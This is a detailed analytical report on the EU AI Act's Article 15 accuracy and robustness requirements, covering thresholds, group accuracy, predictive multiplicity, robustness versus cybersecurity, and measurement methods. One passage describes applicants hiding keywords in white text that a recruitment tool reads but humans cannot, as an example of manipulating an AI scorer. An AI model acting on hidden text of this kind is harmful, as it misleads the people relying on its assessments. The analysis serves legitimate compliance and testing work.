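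"The average human" is a difficult benchmark to apply because the average dermatologist and the best one may differ widely in accuracy, and the gap between a dermatologist and a general practitioner may be wider still. Suppose dermatologists find 90% of melanomas with a specificity of 97%. The tool with 95% for both misses fewer melanomas but raises more false alarms, so deciding which is better requires weighing the two errors. If a doctor makes the final decision, the provider should also measure the doctor's accuracy with the tool, which may differ from the accuracy of either alone.

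For the recruitment tool, the comparison can be circular. If the test set treats recruiters' past judgements as the correct answers, the recruiters are perfectly accurate by definition, and a tool that copies their prejudices gets a high score. A provider could use later job performance instead, but would have that data only for people who were hired.

The state of the art is the only comparison named in the Act. Schnurr argues for a lenient reading, in which a level of accuracy counts as state of the art only if it is unexceptional and has been established for a reasonable time. Otherwise a single outstanding product would immediately make every competitor unlawful. This reading agrees with the Commission's instruction to the standards bodies that the state of the art means accepted good practice. It also favours companies that lag behind, and the CERRE members that supported the project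 included Amazon and Microsoft, as well as two public regulators. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the content.

Comparing a system with its competitors has two further problems. Competitors' published figures usually come from different test data, so a tool with 93% sensitivity on difficult images may be better than one with 96% on easy ones. The competitors may also all be inadequate. If every recruitment tool on the market wrongly rejects a third of qualified applicants, matching them doesn't make that rate acceptable.

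The remaining method derives the required accuracy from the harm that errors would cause. Suppose the health service decides that screening may miss at most 10 of the 200 melanomas, and its dermatologists have 5,000 follow-up appointments. The first limit requires a sensitivity of at least 95%. At that sensitivity, 190 appointments go to people with melanoma, which leaves room for 4,810 false alarms among the 99,800 healthy people. Specificity must therefore be at least 95.2%. The sensitive tool narrowly fails, because its 5,180 alarms exceed the 5,000 appointments.

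This method fits the Act best, since the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. An outsider can also follow each step from the harm to the threshold. Its weak point is the starting figure, because someone has to decide that 10 missed melanomas are tolerable, and the company that sells the tool has an interest in a high number. For tasks that have no comparator or whose accuracy is hard to measure, Schnurr suggests a version of this method that requires the system to be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users. If that requirement is taken literally, no system that makes mistakes could meet it. It also leaves out people who are not users, such as job applicants, who suffer most of the harm from a bad recruitment tool.

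A provider would do best to derive the threshold from tolerable harm and then check it against the other three. A threshold below existing practice or the state of the art needs a special reason. Schnurr would allow such systems when their benefits to society outweigh the risks of lower accuracy, but would require the provider to prove that they do. For example, a melanoma tool that is somewhat less accurate than a dermatologist might qualify in a region with no dermatologists.

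He also proposes that meeting his general rule could create a presumption of conformity. Under the current Act, matching average human accuracy gives a provider a good argument for conformity but doesn't create a legal presumption of it.

### Accuracy for particular groups

An overall figure can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose 180 of the 200 people with melanoma have light skin and 20 have dark skin. If the tool finds 176 melanomas in the first group and 14 in the second, its overall sensitivity is 95%, but its sensitivity is 98% for people with light skin and only 70% for people with dark skin.

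That is why the breakdown by "specific persons or groups of persons" in the technical documentation matters. The instructions for use must include this breakdown only "when appropriate", so an assessor may see figures that the deployer does not. Combinations of characteristics matter too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients but still contain too few black women to reveal a problem.

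The Act requires providers to report these differences, but Article 15 doesn't state how large they may be, or that every group must reach the same threshold. Equal accuracy can also mean different things. Suppose a tool has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity in two groups, but melanoma is ten times as common in the first. If 3.7% of alarms are right in the first group, only about 0.4% are right in the second. People with the same actual health have the same chance of a correct result in either group, but an alarm is much less reliable in the second. A provider has to choose which kind of equality matters for the task and explain why. For the melanoma tool, equal sensitivity seems more important, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

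Testing by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. For ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, this means processing data that EU privacy law specially protects. Under a new Article 4a in the 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.

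Two of the conditions affect how a provider organises its tests. No other party may have access to the data, so it is difficult to hire an outside laboratory for this part of the testing. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may then be unable to repeat the calculation, so it should record the group results in enough detail to serve as evidence later.

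### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A recruitment firm might train two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly, and find that one invites an applicant whom the other rejects. A random number used in training may determine which model the firm sells.

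In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should measure this disagreement and make it available to deployers. Developers first find the most accurate model they can. They then train many variants and keep every one whose classification accuracy is at most ε below the best, where ε is a small margin they choose. The models they keep form the "Rashomon set", named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

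For each person, the conflict ratio is the share of models in this set that disagree with the majority:

conflict ratio = min(number of models answering yes, number answering no) / number of models

If 130 of 200 models would invite an applicant and 70 would reject them, the conflict ratio is 70 / 200, or 0.35. The minimum is 0, when all models agree, and the maximum is 0.5. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in a data set whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. When δ is 0, this is the share of people for whom at least one model disagrees with the others.

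The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployer can run it on a new applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers send cases with high conflict to a person instead of relying on the system alone.

Finding the variants is the difficult part, since nobody can list every good model of a complex type. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested an easier substitute, retraining the model repeatedly with different settings and different random samples of the training data. Varying the data was essential. They built an artificial data set in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so good models should split evenly on those cases. 10,000 decision trees trained on identical data missed much of this disagreement, while only 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample, came much closer to its true level. Experiments with US census data on employment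 showed the same pattern. A provider that changes only the random seed could therefore wrongly conclude that its model's decisions are stable.

They also compared their shortcut with an algorithm that finds every good model among small decision trees. On COMPAS, a US data set about whether defendants reoffend, the algorithm found over two million models. For 52% of the people, at least one of these models made a different prediction from the others. The shortcut found such disagreement for 48% of the people, using just 500 models.

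These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a person is counted even if only one of 500 models gives a different prediction from the rest. The definition of "comparable" can also be loose. In the main employment experiment, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and the margin, ε, was 0.1, so a model that was right only 67.6% of the time could still join the set. Few providers would regard the two models as interchangeable. With other types of model, the researchers used a margin of 0.02, and varying the data still revealed more conflict. The benefit of varying the data is therefore better established than any particular rate of disagreement.

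A decision can have a low conflict ratio and still be wrong. If all 200 recruitment models learned from the same prejudiced decisions, they may all reject a good applicant. The ratio is a useful measure of how much a decision depends on arbitrary choices in development, but it can't replace a comparison with correct answers.

The legal argument is weaker than the technical one. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that the Act requires providers to give information about a system's performance for specific individuals, but they omit the words "or groups of persons" when they quote Annex IV and Article 13. The full passages fit more easily with an ordinary breakdown by group, especially as a provider seldom knows which individuals its customers will assess. The words "specific persons" must still mean something, so reading them as a requirement about individuals is possible. Frohnapfel and colleagues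 concede that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals, and that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties. Conflict ratios are best treated as a useful extra for systems that decide about people, and a provider that omits them is unlikely to breach Article 15 for that reason alone.

### Should standards set the numbers?

If a standard set accuracy thresholds, providers would know when they had done enough to comply, and deployers could compare products. Fixed thresholds would also stop providers from choosing ones that their products happen to meet. This matters especially for most Annex III systems, because no outsider has to check the provider's choice before sale.

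Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds "cannot work", because high-risk systems are too diverse and the choices involve value judgements as well as technical ones. They add that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates, and that European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions. They expect the accuracy standard to prescribe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already taken this approach. In its non-binding accuracy guide (2025), it asks for minimum levels to be set in advance but lets the provider choose the metrics and the levels.

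The screening example supports part of their case. A program that always answers "yes" would satisfy a rule that melanoma tools need 95% sensitivity. Adding a minimum specificity of 95% would exclude that program, but a tool that met both minimums might still be unsuitable for mass screening, where it would raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, and reasonable at a specialist clinic.

But this argument applies only to thresholds that ignore context. It doesn't rule out a threshold for one task, in one setting, with an agreed test set. Schnurr thinks precise thresholds can rarely work across all high-risk systems, and prefers standards for individual risk domains, with common metrics, test procedures and perhaps shared test data. He recognises that a threshold that is too strict keeps useful systems off the market, while one that is too lenient gives legal cover to harmful ones. The European Commission's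 request leaves room for such standards by allowing specifications for particular sectors and, for accuracy, "suitably defined levels" for certain systems.

Medical imaging is a good candidate for numerical minimums because the task is narrow, doctors can often establish the correct answer later, and the harm from each kind of error is fairly well understood. Recruitment is a poor candidate because experts disagree about what a correct decision is, but a standard could still require every provider to report the same few metrics, separately and by group, and to show how it derived its thresholds. Providers would still choose the level of accuracy, but they could no longer hide a weak result by reporting only the metrics that make their system look good.

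## What does robustness mean in Article 15, and how much of it is required?

A declared accuracy figure holds only under conditions like those of the test. Article 15(4) covers worse conditions, such as a faulty scanner or a file with half its data missing.

The Act comes closest to defining robustness in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not strictly binding. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, high-risk systems should be resilient to undesirable behaviour caused by limitations in the system or its environment, such as "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations". The recital also mentions fail-safe plans, which let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects an anomaly or leaves preset boundaries. Robustness under the Act can therefore include stopping, although a plain accuracy score would count a missing answer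 as an error.

### Faults and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the most detailed legal analysis of Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They interpret paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones.

Suppose the recruitment tool's extraction software merges the two columns of a nurse's CV, so that her job titles land beside the wrong dates. This is a fault under paragraph 4, because nobody intended it. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, such as when another applicant copies the job advertisement into his CV in white letters on a white background. Recruiters can't see the words, but the tool reads them and raises his score.

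A third applicant downloads a free CV template without knowing that its designer has hidden popular keywords in white text. The designer acted deliberately, but the applicant gets her higher score by accident. Her file may contain the same hidden words as the second applicant's, and the weakness is the same, because the tool reads text that people can't see. A provider would do best to record this case under both paragraphs and fix the weakness to the stricter of the two standards.

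Machine-learning researchers would describe all three cases as robustness problems. They call resistance to accidental changes non-adversarial or natural robustness, and resistance to deliberate manipulation adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues match non-adversarial robustness to the Act's "robustness" and adversarial robustness to its "cybersecurity". An engineer who has tested a model only against attacks may therefore report excellent robustness but have almost no evidence that the model meets the Act's robustness requirement in paragraph 4.

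The match is only approximate, as Nolte and colleagues acknowledge, because both legal terms reach beyond the model:

| Event | Usual research term | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants begin to write CVs in a new style | Non-adversarial robustness | 4 |
| The tool's server breaks down | Outside most research on model robustness | 4 |
| An applicant hides keywords in white text | Adversarial robustness | 5 |
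| An outsider floods the server with requests | Outside most research on model robustness | 5 |
| An outsider steals the model | Adversarial robustness, in a broad sense | 5 |

The new style of CV is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. A hospital causes another such shift when it buys a better X-ray machine, and software trained on the old images may perform worse on the new ones. Neither change is obviously an "error, fault or inconsistency", but Nolte and colleagues place such shifts under paragraph 4, and the recital's reference to "unexpected situations" supports their reading. Even if paragraph 4 is read more narrowly, paragraph 1 would still require consistent performance.

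Paragraph 5 also has a gap, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties". That phrase poorly describes a recruiter who uses legitimate access to manipulate the scores, and deliberate manipulation is hardly a fault under paragraph 4. The provider would have to address this manipulation mainly as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under Article 9.

Much of the confusion over terms comes from the Act's history. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission included resistance to attacks in "technical robustness". The Commission's 2021 draft moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity, but Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the older meaning, as do some later writers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, treats manipulation, changing data and broken components as matters of technical robustness.

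The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity has practical consequences. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires organisational as well as technical measures, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, mentions only technical solutions. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also give a presumption of conformity with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act's definition of a threat includes accidents, which makes the scope of such a certificate unclear. It is safer to assume that the presumption doesn't extend to robustness, because the AI Act's provision on these certificates mentions only cybersecurity.

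### "Appropriate" or "as resilient as possible"?

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible. Taken literally, paragraph 4 would require providers to keep adding safeguards indefinitely, because a system with two backup servers could always have a third.

Nolte and colleagues treat Article 15(1) as the general principle and Article 15(4) as its specific form for robustness. On their reading, a system is appropriately robust if it is as resilient as possible within the limits set by Articles 8 and 9. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance between the measures that serve different requirements, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is judged acceptable. Because risk management is continuous, the provider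 also has to reconsider the level of robustness regularly.

They conclude that the robustness duty is stricter than the cybersecurity duty, which only requires systems to be "resilient". They suggest that this is because providers largely control accidental causes of failure but can't control attackers. That explanation fits software bugs better than failures caused by a system's surroundings. For example, the maker of the scan software has little influence over how a hospital maintains its scanners.

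The most serious objection is that these limits leave little of the stricter standard. Purpose, state of the art, balance and acceptable risk already determine what level is "appropriate", for accuracy and cybersecurity as well as robustness. If they also determine what is "possible", paragraph 4 adds nothing to paragraph 1. Article 9(5) is also a weaker limit than it first appears because, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". A provider that has reached an acceptable level of risk may therefore still have to reduce it further.

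The two paragraphs can be reconciled if they differ in what the provider has to justify. A provider could stop once it had met a well-chosen threshold if the standard were only "appropriate", but "as resilient as possible" means it must also explain why it rejected further available measures.

This resembles ALARP, a principle of safety regulation that requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses ALARP to interpret acceptable residual risk. In British safety law, a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The AI Act contains no such test, so a court could demand more or less than British law does.

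Suppose the scan software finds 94% of tumours on clean scans and 89% on noisy ones, and the maker's threshold for noisy scans is 88%. A simple filter would raise the 89% to 92% without affecting results on clean scans. The software meets the threshold without the filter, but a maker that leaves the filter out can hardly call the product as resilient as possible.

Retraining the model on noisy images instead would raise sensitivity on noisy scans to 93%, but lower it to 90% on clean ones. If 2% of tumours appear on noisy scans, the retrained model would find two more of every 10,000 tumours on noisy scans than the filtered version, but 392 fewer on clean scans. The maker can reject retraining under Article 9(4), because it would reduce accuracy far too much for the robustness gained.

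Researchers disagree about whether a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Nolte and colleagues cite studies in which greater robustness lowered accuracy, and other researchers who believe a model can have both. A provider that relies on the trade-off should therefore measure it on its own system.

### Why the whole system counts

Article 15 applies to AI systems, but most machine-learning research tests only the model, usually on stored data. Nolte and colleagues list sensors, databases, user interfaces, network connections and the processing of inputs and outputs among a system's other components. A model may tolerate noisy scans very well and still be part of an unsafe product if the network drops the last image of a series or the screen shows the previous patient's result.

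The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) gives several examples of such failures in its guide to robustness. In one, a system ranks employees for promotion using data from several company databases. If one database fails to deliver an employee's records, the system may rank that person too low, even though the model works as designed. The provider in the example assumes that this could happen to any employee. Its system alerts staff to employees about whom it has less information than average, and produces an alternative ranking that uses estimates for the missing data.

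The alert is the better of these two measures, because the estimates come from employees with complete records, who may differ from those without them. If the gaps are mostly in the records of people who joined through a takeover, the estimates could introduce a new error.

AESIA also recommends testing on hardware that matches the final installation in memory, speed and numerical precision. The provider in its example measures how fast the system processes evaluations, because a late score could harm an employee's position in the ranking.

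Fallback plans are also part of the system. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. How safe a shutdown is depends on what the system is used for. Recruiters can read CVs themselves for a week, but a hospital that has reduced its radiology staff since buying the scan software may have nobody to read the scans. The provider has to consider this when it designs the fallback, and tell the hospital what staff the fallback requires.

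### Can a provider test the parts and add up the results?

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires providers to assess each component individually and derive the system's overall performance from the results. They infer this partly from paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as possible targets of attack.

Component tests are useful because they show where a failure begins, and a provider that replaces one part can repeat only the test for that part. But the proposal goes too far as a reading of the law. The list in paragraph 5 concerns attacks and applies only "where appropriate". Article 9(6) also requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, and a file containing only component results does not include a test of the system.

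Combining test results for separate components also requires assumptions that often fail, such as that the components fail independently. If a system needs all three of its parts to work, each part works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the system works 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.0% of the time. If a main computer and its backup each fail 2% of the time, both fail together 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, again assuming independence. But if both run the same model, an image that causes one to fail will also cause the other to fail. If all their failures are of this kind, both fail together 2% of the time, fifty times the calculated rate.

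Parts of a system can also pass their own tests but fail in combination. Suppose the scan software compresses images before analysing them. The compression passes because radiologists see no difference, and the model passes on uncompressed images. Together they miss small tumours, because compression removes fine texture that the model relies on. A fallback that sends a scan to a radiologist whenever the model is unsure can fail in a similar way, because the model may be confident and wrong about a bad image.

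The sum can also be too pessimistic, since a later component or a person may correct an earlier error. Aggregation is reasonable for parts that fail independently, such as separate power supplies. For most other parts, the provider needs to test the complete system, including some tests in which testers deliberately break a component. Nolte and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend a formal description of the whole evaluation, including how technical solutions depend on one another.

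### The case for standards tailored to the context

The coming European standard on robustness is part of a series that applies to all sectors. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that such a standard will be too general to tell providers what to do. They criticise ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an existing technical report on neural networks, for defining robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do.

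They propose that providers specify both the "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and the "robustness to what", meaning the disturbances it must withstand. Both depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. A video filter for children should keep its precision when conditions worsen, because showing a harmful video is worse than blocking a harmless one. For a system that detects shoplifters, recall may matter more. The tests also differ by type of data, since images can be blurred and text can contain typing errors.

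Providers can use this distinction without waiting for a standard. For example, a provider of scan software can state that the software's sensitivity stays above 90% on images from four named scanners, up to a stated level of noise, and that it returns no result above that level. An assessor can check this statement, but not the claim that the software "is robust".

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of disease detection to show how much context matters. Both measured the AUROC of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, before and after a disturbance. In the first, researchers subjected a kidney cancer model to six kinds of adversarial attack. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

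The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two teams may have wanted to study different things, and a commercial version of either product would have to cope with both attacks and unfamiliar patients. Under Article 15, the attacks on the kidney model are a cybersecurity matter, so only the tuberculosis study tests robustness in the Act's sense.

Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared principles and terms, and add several layers:

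- standards for individual domains, such as healthcare, that translate the legal duties into measurable criteria;
- a catalogue of possible disturbances for each domain, with their causes and suggested remedies;
- a repository of good practice, maintained by the European standards organisations, to which providers could contribute methods and experience;
- guidance in that repository on suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities.

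They relied on the Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies. The Commission replaced that request in 2025, but the new one still partly supports them. Where standards can't address every intended purpose, the Commission requires them to cover at least a range of technical options that providers can assess for their own systems. It sets specific requirements for sector standards only on accuracy and human oversight. The committee could therefore meet the request with a single general robustness standard, as long as that standard offered enough options.

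The Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued for a small number of general standards, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to deliver, and since the one for robustness is already late, a separate one for each domain would probably take years. But a general standard lets providers choose the disturbances, and they have an incentive to choose ones their products withstand. The catalogue would address this, and could be useful even if incomplete. Tamponi and colleagues want it to be exhaustive, though they concede that nobody can identify every risk.

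The repository could be updated faster than a standard, but following its advice would not create a presumption of conformity. It would also depend on companies describing their failures where competitors and authorities could read about them, and Tamponi and colleagues don't explain why companies would do that.

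## How is robustness measured?

A robustness test compares a system's performance under normal conditions with its performance under worse ones, so the provider has to choose those worse conditions before choosing a method.

### From the intended purpose to a list of conditions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of the third part of an international series, gives the most detailed public instructions for this step. It covers neural networks, the type of model behind most current image and language software, and describes two ways to find conditions. Working top-down, the provider starts with the intended purpose and breaks the setting into factors, such as weather, lighting and road surface for a car. Working bottom-up, the provider starts with disturbances and failures observed in real use. Only the top-down method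 may be possible at the start of a project, because there are no field data yet.

Take a system that watches patients on hospital wards. Every ten minutes it reads a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen and classifies the patient as stable or deteriorating. Its manufacturer intends it for adults on general wards. The list might begin like this:

| Condition | Why it is on the list | Test | Required result |
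|---|---|---|---|
| Patient moves and the signal is noisy | Intended purpose: patients are awake | Add noise to stored recordings | At least 85% accuracy |
| Oxygen sensor slips off | Risk analysis | Delete the signal; unplug a real sensor | Alert a nurse within a minute |
| Hospital uses another make of sensor | Intended purpose: many hospitals | Recordings from such a hospital | At least 90% accuracy |
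| Network connection drops | Risk analysis | Cut the connection | Local alarm keeps working |
| Most patients are over 80 | Intended purpose: all adults | Separate test set | At least 90% accuracy |

The last column matters because "robust" can mean several things. ISO/IEC distinguishes stability, where the output must not change at all, from sensitivity, where it may change within a limit. For the loose sensor, the system should instead detect the fault and hand over to a person.

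Conditions outside the intended purpose can be worth testing too. For example, the monitor is for adults, but someone on the ward might connect a child to it. Testing it on children's data wouldn't make it suitable for them, but the hospital would learn what happens in that case.

Conditions also occur together, and the five in the table form 26 combinations of two or more, including ten pairs. ISO/IEC asks testers to test each condition separately where possible, and then to test "meaningful combinations". Movement and a loose sensor are an obvious pair to test, because movement loosens sensors.

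### The measures, and a misleading average

Let A(clean) be the accuracy on normal inputs and A(c) the accuracy under condition c. A can be classification accuracy, sensitivity or any other metric that suits the task.

- Accuracy drop = A(clean) − A(c), in percentage points.
- Relative robustness = A(c) / A(clean), the fraction of normal accuracy that remains.
- Worst-condition accuracy = the lowest A(c) among all conditions tested.
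- Certified accuracy = (number of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out a different answer anywhere in a defined region around the input) / (number of test inputs).

Certified accuracy requires formal verification. Ordinary tests are enough for the others.

Suppose the ward monitor is right 94% of the time on clean inputs, 88% under noise and 61% when a sensor fails. Of every 10,000 readings, 9,000 are clean, 800 are noisy and 200 are taken with a failed sensor.

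| Condition | Share of readings | Accuracy | Accuracy drop | Relative robustness | Errors per 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 94% | – | 1.00 | 540 |
| Noise | 8% | 88% | 6 points | 0.94 | 96 |
| Sensor failure | 2% | 61% | 33 points | 0.65 | 78 |

The average weighted by frequency is 0.90 × 94% + 0.08 × 88% + 0.02 × 61% = 92.9%, only about one point below the clean figure. Anyone who saw the average alone would think that the system's accuracy hardly drops in practice. Even if accuracy during sensor failure fell from 61% to 50%, the average would lose only 0.2 points, and a three-point improvement under noise would more than offset that loss.

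These failures also cluster. A sensor that slips off at midnight may stay off until morning, so one patient gets unreliable answers all night while the rest of the ward gets good ones. The worst-condition accuracy of 61% makes the problem easy to see.

A manufacturer can raise an unweighted average over the bad conditions without improving the product. Here the average is 74.5%, but it rises to 85% if the manufacturer adds three mild disturbances with 92% accuracy each. Adding mild disturbances can't raise worst-condition accuracy, but that measure depends on how severe the tester makes each condition. Enough noise will defeat any system, so the tester needs to justify the severity based on real use.

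The drop in accuracy can also be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. It calls the first model more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. A hospital would prefer the second, which is more accurate both before and after the drop.

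One method in the ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust if its accuracy drops by less than a threshold set beforehand. A ward monitor with 62% accuracy on clean inputs and 61% during sensor failure would pass easily, because its accuracy was already too low to fall much. A provider should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each condition as well as a maximum drop.

Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general quality by defining effective robustness as A(c) − β(A(clean)), where β(A(clean)) is the accuracy under condition c that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy typically reach. A positive value means the model is more accurate under c than its clean accuracy would predict. They also use "relative robustness" in another sense, for the difference in A(c) between a model with a protective measure and the same model without it. Since the term has no settled meaning, a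 test report should state the formula it uses.

### Graded corruptions and missing inputs

The easiest test is to damage data on purpose. The tester takes a test set with known answers, applies one disturbance at several strengths, runs the system on each damaged copy and plots accuracy against strength. Everything else stays the same, so the disturbance must have caused any fall in accuracy.

Each disturbance should imitate something that happens in use. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) tests software that outlines structures in abdominal CT scans. It uses blur over 3 or 7 pixels to imitate differences in scanner sharpness, and random noise with a standard deviation of 10 or 25 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255) to imitate detector noise. To imitate a scanner with lower resolution, it shrinks images to a half or a quarter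 of their size and enlarges them again. The software also received a box, derived from the correct answer, that marked where to look. In a clinic the box would be less precise, so the measured performance is an upper estimate.

Testing with generic noise and blur isn't enough for most products. The benchmark *MedFM-Robust* (2026) combines twelve general disturbances with artefacts specific to eight kinds of medical imaging, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans and the shadows in ultrasound. It has five levels of severity, calibrated by a measure of how similar the damaged image looks to the original. However, a small change in appearance can still matter clinically, since a faint blur can erase a small tumour.

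A model's performance is worth reporting at every level of alteration tested. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image models at seven levels of altered contrast and found that their ranking changed with the level. The model with the best average may therefore not be the best at the contrast level a particular hospital's equipment produces.

Systems that process text need to be tested with disturbances designed for text. ISO/IEC gives examples from a method called CheckList, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address, then checking that the output stays the same. For a recruitment tool, a tester could introduce two typing errors into each of 2,000 CVs and count how many applicants move across the cut-off. The test is inexpensive to run because it needs no correct answers, but it measures only consistency, so a tool that rejected every applicant would get a perfect score.

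The same procedure applies to missing inputs. The tester deletes one field or signal at a time, then plausible groups of them. Deleting values at random is a weak test if real gaps have a pattern. Blood-pressure readings, for example, may be missing mostly for restless patients, whose other signals are also worse.

Passing a standard corruption test may also mean less than it used to, because the model may have seen similar corruptions in training. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression, dates from a time when models trained on clean pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now learn from huge collections of web images that already contain such corruptions.

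One study tested 58 models on more than 130,000 images using six new, deliberately odd distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures and bent vertical lines, each at five strengths. On ImageNet-C, the models' average accuracy was above or close to 60%, and strong models had similar scores. On the new distortions, accuracy was much lower and differed far more between models. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person.

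For a provider, a model's familiarity with a distortion is not a problem if that condition is on the list. If scanners produce noise, it is good that the model has learned to handle it. Familiarity is a problem when the same score is used as evidence of how the model handles the "unexpected situations" in Recital 75. Bizarre distortions test that ability better, but a hospital will never run its scan software on a mosaic of other pictures.

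### Data from other sites, devices, groups and periods

Real differences between places and times are more complex than added noise. To measure robustness to them, the provider holds out all the data from at least one hospital, device type or year, trains and tunes the system on the rest, and then tests it on the held-out data. Splitting the pooled data at random is much easier but does not measure robustness to these differences, because data from every hospital then appears in both training and testing.

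The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that many models for tissue images represent the traces of a particular medical centre more strongly than the relevant biology. Suppose one hospital treats mostly advanced cancers and stains its samples slightly darker. A model can learn that dark means cancer and still score well on a random split, because the test samples come from the same hospital. Only a test on samples from another hospital will show that the model fails when the stain changes.

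*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for traffic-sign models that show how large such effects can be. One model, trained on German signs, classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones. A smaller model scored 95.3%, 87.8% and 83.9%, so it was less accurate than the larger model on German signs but more accurate on Chinese ones. The comparison between countries isn't exact, because only 23 Belgian and 15 Chinese classes of sign had a German equivalent, so the mix of signs differed as well as their appearance.

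When a system scores lower on data from elsewhere, the score doesn't show why. Another hospital, for example, has different scanners, patients and doctors labelling the images, and any of these could be responsible. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as scans of the same patient on two machines, make the cause clearer but are expensive to collect. Data from a few extra sites also can't represent every future customer.

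A model's accuracy can change when the mix of people using it changes, even if its output for each person stays the same. Suppose a speech recogniser is 96% accurate for men and 90% for women. Its overall accuracy is 93% if half the speakers are women, but 91.2% in a workplace where 80% are. ISO/IEC counts such a change in the mix as a robustness concern. A provider with results for each group can calculate the new figure without running another test.

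### Do synthetic corruptions predict performance under natural shift?

If a system's performance on artificially corrupted data predicted its performance at a new hospital, providers could save most of the cost of collecting data there. Two large experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether it does.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, for which other researchers had repeated the original collection of test photographs as closely as they could. The correlation between models' effective robustness on these new photographs and their effective robustness to artificial changes was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Training methods that worked well against artificial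 changes mostly did not improve robustness to the natural shifts.

Five years later, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had learned from the same clear-weather street photographs. The researchers tested them on 15 artificial corruptions of medium strength, and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. Average performance on the artificial and real conditions had a correlation of 0.76. The individual conditions varied widely:

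| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that a disturbance's name does not reliably indicate how useful it is as a test.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they correlate different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and a generally better model tends to do better in all weather, real or artificial. Taori and colleagues first removed the part of performance that clean accuracy explains, and found little correlation left. The natural shifts also differed, since artificial snow is meant to imitate real snow, while no corruption imitates a new collection of ordinary photographs.

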